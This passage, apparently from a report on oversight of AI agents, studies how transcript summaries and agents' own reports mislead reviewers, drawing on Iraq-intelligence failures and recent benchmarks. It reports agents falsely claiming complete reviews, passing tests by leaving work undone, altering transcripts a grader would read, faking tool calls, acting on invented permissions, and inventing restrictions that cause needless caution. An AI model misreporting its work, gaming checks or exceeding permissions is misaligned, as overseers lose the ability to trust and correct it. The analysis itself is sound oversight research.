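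A summariser could score 98% for completeness, the figure Sumers and colleagues reported, and still leave out every serious incident if such incidents are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain a serious incident, a summariser that leaves out all 100 incidents and makes important omissions in another 100 routine runs still produces 9,800 complete summaries, or 98%. A summariser that reports every incident but makes important omissions in 200 routine runs gets the same score.

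Checking a random sample may not reveal which of the two a company has. If one run in 1,000 contains an incident, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The company needs a separate test with many runs that do contain incidents, either real or staged by testers. Even if a summariser reports the incident in all 100 test runs, its true omission rate could be as high as 3.6%, using a 95% confidence interval. Mohammadi gives the same upper limit for the false alarm rate after finding no false alarms in 100 clean runs.

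### What language models leave out of long records

Some of the most careful measurements of omission come from hospitals, where language models now summarise patients' records for doctors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. The difference was smaller in another evaluation it cites, which found omissions in 47% of emergency-department summaries by the older model GPT-4 and invented statements in 42%.

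Lin and colleagues trained an omission detector on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the medical notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in a summary, and a language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. They tested it on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave two clinicians the ten most important apparent omissions from each. At least one clinician judged an average of 5.6 of the ten to be real and clinically meaningful. The figure might be lower if both clinicians had to agree, but there may also have been omissions they never saw, because they reviewed at most ten candidates per summary from this detector.

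This approach works because doctors have written such summaries for decades, which gives the detector many examples of what people thought important. Agent oversight has no such archive. A detector trained on ordinary runs might also rank a new kind of misconduct low, because the old summaries would never have mentioned it.

Omissions are hard to detect automatically because, unlike invented claims, they leave no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Their method chooses a fact in the source, alters the source, and tests whether the summary depends on that fact. They tried it on 80 matched pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair covered the chosen fact and the other omitted it. After they corrected for changes that merely reworded the source, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is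 perfect. Someone also has to choose the fact in advance, so the method is of little use for incidents nobody expected.

Where a fact appears in the source can affect whether a model uses it. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes research showing that models give too much weight to material in certain positions, often the beginning. Models also answer questions less well when the relevant document is in the middle of a long prompt, a problem called "lost in the middle". *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models for this problem by placing the document that contains the answer at five positions among 20.

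*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) similarly measures how many of the facts in human-written summaries a model covers from each position when it summarises several videos. In some settings Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote fluent summaries that covered fewer of these facts, partly because they were shorter and more general, so fluency is a poor guide to completeness. None of these tests used agent transcripts, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. A company could measure it by inserting the same incident near the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical transcripts and counting how often its summariser reports the incident from each position.

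*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared what users had told the agent before compaction in real coding sessions with what survived in the handoff summary. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can often recover facts about the product by rereading its files, but the user may have stated a prohibition only in conversation. Saving the full history to a file before compaction did not consistently improve the agent's performance.

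An agent that has lost the instruction "don't touch the customer database" is more likely to touch it. If it does, it has no reason to mention a broken rule in its final report, because the rule is no longer in the text it writes the report from.

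## Claims passed on without checking

A summary can also mislead through what it includes. Unchecked claims are hard to recognise because the details that would help, such as who made the claim and how they knew, are often cut first. The intelligence on Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants went wrong in this way at almost every step.

### How one informant became several sources

Curveball, the informant behind most of that intelligence, was an Iraqi chemical engineer. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to let the Americans question him. It passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected intelligence from human sources for the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 of his reports. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* recounts that Defense HUMINT officials saw their service as a mere "conduit" and left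 it to analysts to decide whether he was telling the truth.

The analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, not whether he had been where he claimed to be. The story was both, but a chemical engineer could make up a plausible plant. He described a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers, and travel records later showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. When satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile trailers supposedly took, analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool them.

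In December 2000 an intelligence report still attributed the claim to "a single source". The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate attributed it to "multiple sensitive sources". Of the four sources, Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the mobile plants and the other three one each. One of the three had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice that this informant was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report. By July analysts were using the report again, and it went into the estimate and later into Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. Another of the three took back his claim after the invasion.

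The commissioners found that articles in the President's Daily Brief used information from a known fabricator months after the warning notice. The articles also credited claims to several sources without making clear that nearly everything came from one.

The number of sources matters because a second report adds evidence only if it isn't a repeat of the first. Suppose an official thinks the plants are as likely to exist as not, and that an informant is three times as likely to report them if they exist than if they don't. One report raises the probability to 75%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises it to 96%. If all three come from one informant repeating himself, the probability stays at 75%. An official who reads "multiple sources" will tend to assume the reports are independent and arrive at 96%, even when they all come from one informant and only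 75% is justified.

The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible. A reader without their training would take the word to mean that he was reliable, although no American agency had been able to question him about his claims.

Hiding the source also made it harder for people with doubts to see that their doubts mattered. In autumn 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the foreign service that handled Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy" and worried that Curveball was making things up. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed other sources supported the case. Two of the CIA's most senior operations officials told the commissioners they also hadn't realised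 how much depended on Curveball.

The doubts about Curveball then went through a summary. On 19 December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a meeting that nobody had properly vetted him and that the agency should not rely on him. An analyst argued that he was reliable. The official who wrote up the meeting put the reasons for believing Curveball first, among them that American contractors had built his design and it worked, which showed that such a plant was possible but not that Iraq had one. The news that the foreign service might be losing faith in him came near the end, in a section of questions and answers. The commissioners concluded that criticism of Curveball became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the agency. How far up it got is disputed, and the CIA's director and deputy director both denied that anyone had warned them before Powell's speech.

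People sometimes don't check claims even when checking is easy. In October 2002, American agencies received copies of documents about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The CIA already had doubts about the story but didn't examine the documents for months. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised them as forgeries immediately when it received them. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

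### Agents that report work they did not do

An AI agent's summary of its own work can be unreliable. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent 80 files to check and fix. The agent supplied a full report saying that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

That story is second-hand, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found the same behaviour in a controlled test called OverclaimBench. They count an agent as overclaiming when its final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, whatever its intent and even if its conclusions are right.

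The test has five tasks. In each, the agent must review a set of files and write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 files)

Smyth and colleagues hid one to four defects in each set, such as a switched-off fraud alarm. Every set was short enough for the main commercial models to take in at once, so length does not explain why those models skipped files. The prompts applied no pressure and invited the agent to describe how it had scoped its review, so an agent that left out a gap did so despite this invitation.

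Twelve models took part: eight commercial models, each running in its developer's own coding software, and four models with downloadable weights, all running in Claude Code. Eleven completed each of the five tasks 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews but did the other two tasks, bringing the total to 1,140 runs.

The test of whether an agent had read a file was very lenient. A file counted as "touched" if any tool call, including a subagent's, returned at least one line found in no other file. A text search that returned one such line was enough. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Only 19.3% of runs covered every line. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% still covered less than half of the lines.

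In 80.4% of the 774 runs with an untouched file, the model misled the reader by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Hidden defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
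| Missed files but claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Some reports made outright false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had skipped 46, one of which contained the defect it missed. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't involve reading it, and Terra had never looked at 85 of the modules.

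Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects 58.2% of the time, against 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The misses came from how little the agents read, not from the false claim itself. Agents found 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more, partly because many of these runs were on the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But their readers knew there was more to check. In one such run, Opus 5 gave the number of proofs it had not read and called them the main gap in its report.

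A model, Claude Opus 4.8, also sorted the reports into admissions, silences and false claims. It received each agent's report and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched, which a program had worked out from the transcript, so it only had to judge what the report claimed. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgement eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report made a false claim or was merely silent, which does not affect the 80.4%. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, and a person might draw some of the lines differently, but the gaps between claims and transcripts are large enough to leave little room for a different reading.

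The exact rates probably won't carry over to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the tasks demanding because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. But field data suggest that the problem also occurs outside such tests. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

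### Newer models

OverclaimBench did not test several models now in use, such as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Some of these are better behaved in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was flagged for more serious misalignment about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6 Sol falsely claimed a full review in 34 of 100 runs. If false claims fell in the same proportion, GPT-6 Astra would make about 17, which is still too many to take its reports on trust.

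Better conduct doesn't guarantee better reporting, though. An agent could stay within its permissions and still not mention that a missing file had kept it from doing part of the job.

### Reviewers that believe the write-up

Having a second model check the first model's work helps less if the second reads the first's account of that work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often stopped early, overstated what they had done and played down problems. One agent was setting up new computers with a script that failed, and it reported that the job was done even though it had seen the error messages.

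Another agent had to convert a program so that it could do several things at once and respond to interruptions. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the main part of the job wasn't done. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The agent's report described the work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which a reader could easily take for a sensible engineering decision.

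Greenblatt used other agents as reviewers, and they caught many such cases, especially when he told them not to trust existing descriptions. But after reading some write-ups, the reviewers believed that an agent had succeeded when it had cheated, occasionally even after he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. In one project, he asked a model to compare several attempts at a task and merge them. The model didn't mention that one attempt had scored well only by cheating, and he wasted time on the merged version. When he asked about the cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

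This is one person's experience, mostly with very hard tasks that agents worked on alone for long periods, and Greenblatt expects routine programming to go better. He gave about a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year. OverclaimBench tested later Claude models on long but entirely feasible tasks and still found that every model made false claims, so progress by summer 2026 was at best partial.

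A reviewer that accepts the write-up adds no independent evidence. Suppose an agent reports that the tests passed, a summariser repeats it, and a monitor cites the agent's report as grounds for clearing the run. A person may then see three texts that agree, but they all come from one source, as Curveball's 100 reports did. The monitor would be a second source only if it had looked at the test results.

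### Claims that pass through a subagent

A lead agent that sees only its subagents' results is in much the same position as the analysts who read Curveball's reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

A false claim can pass through several layers of reporting without anyone misquoting it. Suppose a subagent has 30 files to check, opens 12 and reports that it checked all 30 and found no problems. The lead agent combines this with three similar reports and writes that a full review of 120 files found no problems. A summariser then writes that the agent completed a full review. The lead agent and the summariser both accurately repeated what they received, so anyone who compares each text only with the one before it will find no error. The final summary also leaves out that four subagents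 did the work and that only their own reports support the claim.

The more reports a summary combines, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If seven subagents each describe their share of the work correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the statement that the whole job is complete will be true in only about 70% of runs (0.95⁷).

Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation by requiring subagents in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600, using six of the commercial models. With subagents, the agents found 69.6% of the hidden defects instead of 49.9%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But when a review was incomplete, the final report was more likely to be misleading with subagents (93.8% of cases) than without them (80.7%).

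Overall, delegation still misled fewer readers. The percentages work out to 276 misleading reports out of 600 without subagents and 183 with them. The largest change was in how the incomplete reviews misled readers. The share that falsely claimed a full review fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while the share that didn't mention the gap rose from about 20% to about 43%. This would happen if the lead agent didn't know what its subagents had skipped, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

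Agents can check the claims they receive. In one of the successful runs, Claude Fable 5 had six subagents read the payments service line by line and reported that it had then checked every serious finding against the source code. That would catch a false alarm, but not a defect in a file that a subagent had wrongly reported as clean, because there would be no finding to check.

### Permissions that nobody gave

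An agent has little reason to doubt a handoff summary because it reads the summary as its own notes. Compaction often drops prohibitions, as the previous section described, but it can also add rules and permissions that never existed.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often this happens in made-up office and coding tasks. Each task came with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, which Chu compared with the summaries. A simple program picked out suspicious summaries, and Chu counted an error only if two AI readers agreed.

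On new test tasks, 1.2% of summaries by one small model (Qwen3-8B) and 2.4% by another (gpt-oss-20b) contained a restriction that the record did not support. Unsupported permissions, which are more dangerous, appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that the program had flagged, and two people who reread a sample found more errors than the AI readers did. Low rates can also add up over a long run. At 1.3% per summary, a run with eight compactions has about a 10% chance of producing at least one unsupported permission, if the errors are independent.

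In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval. According to the agent's handoff summary, he had approved it on condition that a maintenance window was open. Chu restored the task to the moment of compaction and let the agent continue from this summary four times. The agent renamed the folder in two of those runs, but never when Chu replaced the false sentence with meaningless filler.

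Across 30 such summaries, agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original text and 7 of 120 with the filler. Agents given the full history instead of a summary took none. Chu decided to combine these results only after seeing them, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For invented restrictions, Chu's planned test found no significant effect on whether agents asked for approval.

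A small change to the agent's instructions prevented most of the invented restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. Unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the tasks used for development, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents asked for approvals they needed about as often as before. The change did not significantly reduce unauthorised actions, so it mainly stops agents from being needlessly cautious. It also relies on someone having written down every requirement.

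These were small models on artificial tasks, but larger ones have had similar problems in training. Chu cites OpenAI reports of an agent that obeyed restrictions its predecessor had invented in a handoff summary. OpenAI also found summaries that told the next agent to hide failures or invent missing data without disclosing it. It flagged 2.15% of one model's training summaries for this and 0.27% of another's, and it attributes a lower rate in later training to better grading.

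With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since let Codex also keep notes that carry over when the context fills up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents this as a way to avoid compressing the same details repeatedly. This should reduce gradual losses, but it won't remove a false permission that is already in the notes.

### Error, carelessness and deception

A false claim in a summary can be an honest error, a careless statement or a deliberate deception. An honest error is one where the writer looked and got it wrong. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, and in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and approved the proof. The model had the text but apparently recognised the argument instead of checking it.

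Carelessness means making or passing on a claim without checking whether it is true, as the Defense HUMINT Service did with Curveball's reports. Curveball himself deceived his listeners. Some AI agents have also tampered with evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that expected a grader to read their transcripts experimented with altering them, and METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

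Most of what OverclaimBench found is harder to classify, because training that rewards the appearance of success could produce false claims without any intention to deceive. Greenblatt had not seen Claude models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie, and they usually admitted that a job was unfinished when he asked. But when he required one agent to confirm in writing that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, it sometimes did so falsely. He called this effectively a lie, though it doesn't establish what the model was trying to do.

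The immediate harm is the same whether a false claim of review comes from error, carelessness or deception. The reader believes that someone checked a file when nobody did, and a defect in it gets through. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a report therefore needs to know how often such claims are true. In OverclaimBench, 409 reports falsely claimed a full review. Only 366 runs touched every file, so at most 366 reports could have claimed one truthfully. A reader who believed every claim of a full review would have been wrong more than half the time.

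The cause of a false claim matters more when the reader tries to find out the truth. A careless agent may correct itself if someone asks whether it opened every file. An agent that has misread a proof will probably repeat its mistake with the same confidence, and one that is hiding something has a reason to lie again.

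## Wording that changes how serious or certain something seems

A summary can get its facts right and still mislead, because readers judge how certain and how serious those facts are partly from the wording. For example, when American intelligence officials published a version of their secret estimate on Iraq in October 2002, they changed the wording of its main judgements.

### One estimate in two versions

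The agencies issued the classified National Intelligence Estimate on 1 October. Three days later the Director of Central Intelligence released an unclassified White Paper, whose Key Judgments followed the estimate's almost line by line. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
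|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" and two other agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", probably including the same four |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
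| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" agents | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating" agents |
| Hidden programmes | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of Iraq's efforts |

In an intelligence report, the words "we assess" mark a conclusion that analysts drew from incomplete evidence. Without them, renewed production sounds like something the agencies had observed. The change to the stockpile sentence is worse, because it left the figure about the same but removed the agencies' admission that they had little to base it on.

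The last pair is less clear-cut, because the estimate also blamed Iraqi concealment for the gaps in its knowledge. Still, the new wording turned a sentence mainly about how little the agencies could see into an accusation. The public could not compare the two at the time. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004), the government declassified the estimate's Key Judgments only in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

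The intelligence officer in charge of the White Paper told the committee that the change was purely stylistic. When work on the paper began in May, he didn't know whose name would be on it, so he asked the drafter to avoid "we" in case readers wondered who "we" were. He also thought the heading "Key Judgments" made it clear that everything below it was a judgement.

This may well be how the phrases disappeared (the next section covers whether officials also wanted stronger wording), but good style did not require removing them. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". A rule about pronouns also can't explain why someone added "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to the sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons. A committee aide said that neither the CIA's director nor the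 official who had overseen the estimate knew who had added the phrase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

Most of the changes made Iraq seem more dangerous. The committee's vice chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, told reporters that they "broke all in one direction", but the White Paper also added "probably" to its list of chemical agents and softened a passage about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The estimate had called the tubes part of the "compelling evidence" that Iraq was enriching uranium for nuclear weapons again. The White Paper called them a "significant concern" and said that some specialists thought they were for conventional weapons.

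It did not mention that the specialists who disagreed included the Department of Energy, whose staff were the government's nuclear experts. Officials explained that naming the doubters might have helped Iraq choose a cover story. But a reader who learns that "most" specialists believe something will usually assume that the minority is less expert. "Most" also overstated the agreement. Of the four agencies that analysed intelligence from every kind of source, two thought the tubes were for enrichment and two thought they probably weren't.

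The estimate's drafters dropped some caveats when they condensed it into Key Judgments, and officials dropped more when they adapted these for the public White Paper. The Key Judgments stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". Two CIA analysts later told the committee that this sentence should have had a qualifier, as in the body of the estimate.

### Headlines in the President's Daily Brief

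The WMD Commission's *Case Study* criticised the format of the President's Daily Brief and found that the titles of its articles were sometimes more alarmist than the text could support. It concluded that the brief probably made analysts' judgements seem more certain than they were. The commissioners called the daily reports "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate, in a passage the White House (2005) later quoted in a press release.

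The commissioners saw only a limited selection of these articles and did not say how many had misleading titles, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was. Misleading titles are still a risk, because the title is the part that people remember and repeat. Titles may matter even more in reviewing AI agents, because a reviewer with a long list of alerts will probably choose which ones to open by their titles.

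### Five changes in an agent's summary

A model that summarises an agent's work can change its meaning in the same ways. Suppose an agent has the job of stopping an online shop's checkout page from timing out:

| Change | In the transcript | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a hedge | "The payment service may be causing the timeouts." | "The payment service was causing the timeouts." |
| Turning a particular into a generality | Twelve test orders went through, all paid by card. | "Checkout works." |
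| Choosing a headline | The agent opened a file of fake card numbers used for testing. | "Agent accesses card numbers" |
| Ordering | The agent turned off fraud checks for an hour, fixed the timeouts and updated the documentation. | "Fixed the timeouts and updated the documentation, after turning off fraud checks for an hour." |
| Naming an act | The agent got a "permission denied" message and logged in with a different account. | "Worked around an error" or "Bypassed a restriction" |

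The first two changes introduce claims the transcript doesn't support. The other three can mislead even though every word is true. The headline about card numbers is accurate, but it would alarm anyone who didn't know the numbers were fake. The reordered sentence includes the fraud checks but puts them where a hurried reader may miss them.

Both names for the last act are defensible, and they would lead a reviewer to do different things, because people fix errors but expect an agent to obey restrictions. Which name is fairer depends on whether the agent had permission to use the second account, and the summariser may not have that information. Reporting the act itself, "got a permission error and logged in with another account", takes a few more words but lets the reviewer judge.

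### How often models change certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make a claim sound more or less certain when they are supposed to keep its meaning. In one example, a radiologist listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, and a small model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

Five fairly small models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports, paraphrasing each sentence, turning it into news or simplifying it for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the new sentence or the original sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

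How certain something sounds depends partly on the reader, and the 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs often disagreed. GPT-5.4 mini matched the group's average rating better than a typical member did, so it is a reasonable judge, but the rates are approximate.

Depending on the model, between 30% and 49% of the rewritten sentences differed in certainty from the original. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues also tried larger models on the task with the most changes, which was to rewrite a scientific finding as if for *The New York Times*:

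| Model | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (large) | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (small) | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (larger) | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (small) | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (large) | 15.1% | 31.0% |

The larger Claude model overstated certainty less often than the small one, but the larger Gemini model overstated it as often as its smaller counterpart. GPT-5.4 overstated certainty least often but understated it most often. Understatement can also mislead. For example, "the agent may have deleted the table" is a poor summary of a log that shows the deletion. All these models are older than the strongest ones now in use.

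These rates are probably higher than an overseer would see, because the news task encourages confident writing. When the five small models worked on whole scientific abstracts, in tasks that included summarising, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched with the original. But those changes were more lopsided, with increases in certainty 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because they did not check the matching method against human judgements.

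Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. The radiology sentences contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty as the scientific findings, which may give a model more to remove each time. An agent's debugging notes are often full of "maybe" and "probably" too, so a claim that passes from a subagent to a lead agent to a summariser could also lose its hedges gradually.

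Even when told to preserve certainty and given two other instructions about accuracy, the models changed the certainty of about 40% of the scientific findings. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which would help someone who wanted an average over many summaries but does little for a reviewer who has to decide about one run.

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives a checklist for models that grade summaries, and a team could use similar questions to check its own summariser. One question is whether the summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out words such as "may" or "suggests", and another is whether it presents a speculative idea as an established fact.

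### From particular results to general claims

A summary can keep every "may" and "probably" and still claim too much, by extending a result to cases nobody tested. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

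- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, so that a finding about past participants seemed to hold for everyone now
- recommended an action

One trial found that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The trial's conclusion did not cover safety in general or treatment beyond 26 weeks.

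Models that were simply asked to summarise a medical abstract sometimes introduced a generalisation that the original did not contain. The rate was 71% for Llama 3.3 70B, 48% for ChatGPT-4o, 29% for DeepSeek, 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these changes are mild, since changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" was enough to count. But experts who summarised 100 medical articles for other doctors mostly avoided such changes. The models' summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

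Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made them overgeneralise more. DeepSeek's rate rose from 29% to 67% and ChatGPT-4o's from 48% to 61%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 8%. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that one reason models overgeneralise in the first place is that they treat sweeping statements as more credible than they should. A model that barely distinguishes "the drug worked in this trial" from "the drug works" would not treat the change as an inaccuracy.

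The newer models in this test mostly did worse than the older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as a partial exception. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the result is a reason not to assume progress but only weak evidence about today's models. Lowering a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is not a reliable fix either. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% in this test, but made shifts in certainty more common in the experiments by Belem and colleagues.

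For agents, the equivalent of an overgeneralised trial is writing "the tests pass" when the agent ran only some of them, or "the fix works" when it worked once. Whoever sets up a summariser could ask it to report, in the past tense, what the agent ran, how many times and with what result. This is more specific than "be accurate", but nobody in these studies tried it on agent transcripts.

### Loaded words, tone and order

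News summaries are the closest evidence on how models name events. In *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), Pastorino and Moosavi examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 models. One article covered a study that found shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The human summary gave that finding. A model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products, which could be true but also suggests how readers should feel about it.

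Pastorino and Moosavi had three GPT models vote on whether each summary was framed, meaning it pushed a particular interpretation through its emphasis or choice of words. They corrected the results with an expert's labels for 320 summaries. By this measure, about 53% of human-written summaries of political news were framed, as were 31% of those on health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4 often had higher rates than humans in both categories. Smaller models often had lower rates, partly because their summaries were too poor to have a clear angle.

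These models are old, but fluent writers were found to frame more, which gives no reason to expect better models to stop framing. Training may help, since models tuned on the human summaries framed less than the same models without that tuning.

Summaries can also change the tone of their source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The labels differed in about 22% of cases, though some of those differences may be labelling errors. With interviews, GPT-3.5 turned neutral sources into negative summaries 8.6% of the time and negative sources into neutral summaries 11.2% of the time. Together these shifts affected about one interview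 in five, but because they go in opposite directions, averaging them would make the model look almost unbiased.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models kept closer to the order of the source, while people rearranged the material more to suit their argument. Transcripts are chronological, so a summariser that follows their order will mention a deleted database wherever the deletion happened, perhaps after several sentences about routine work, unless it is instructed to put serious events first.

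Readers in the same study rated the human-written summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but rated those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. Fluency is therefore not a reliable sign that a summary is faithful or complete.

### Reassurance and alarm

An experiment on medical misinformation shows that rewriting can make a problem look harmless. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, collected 74 long Japanese health videos and judged 64 misleading and 10 sound. A model then classified each video from its title, its description and some version of what the speaker said. It missed 1 of the 64 misleading videos with the full transcript and 32 with a summary.

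The summaries made both good and bad videos look more trustworthy to the model, rather than simply making it worse at telling them apart. It wrongly flagged 6 of the 10 good videos when it had full transcripts, but only 2 when it had summaries. The summariser had removed words of certainty as well as words of doubt, so it had not simply made speakers sound more certain, as Wake and colleagues first suspected. It had also cut emotional and conversational language, which made technical and institutional terms stand out more and probably made a rambling sales pitch sound like a medical briefing.

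The numbers are small, one person assigned all the labels, and the summariser was a small model from 2024. But the same thing could happen to an agent's transcript. Forty increasingly reckless attempts to get past a login page might become "resolved an authentication issue after several attempts". When Wake and colleagues gave the classifier extracts in the speaker's own words, it missed 9 misleading videos, compared with 32 when it was given a summary. This is a reason to include quotations in any summary that people will use to judge conduct.

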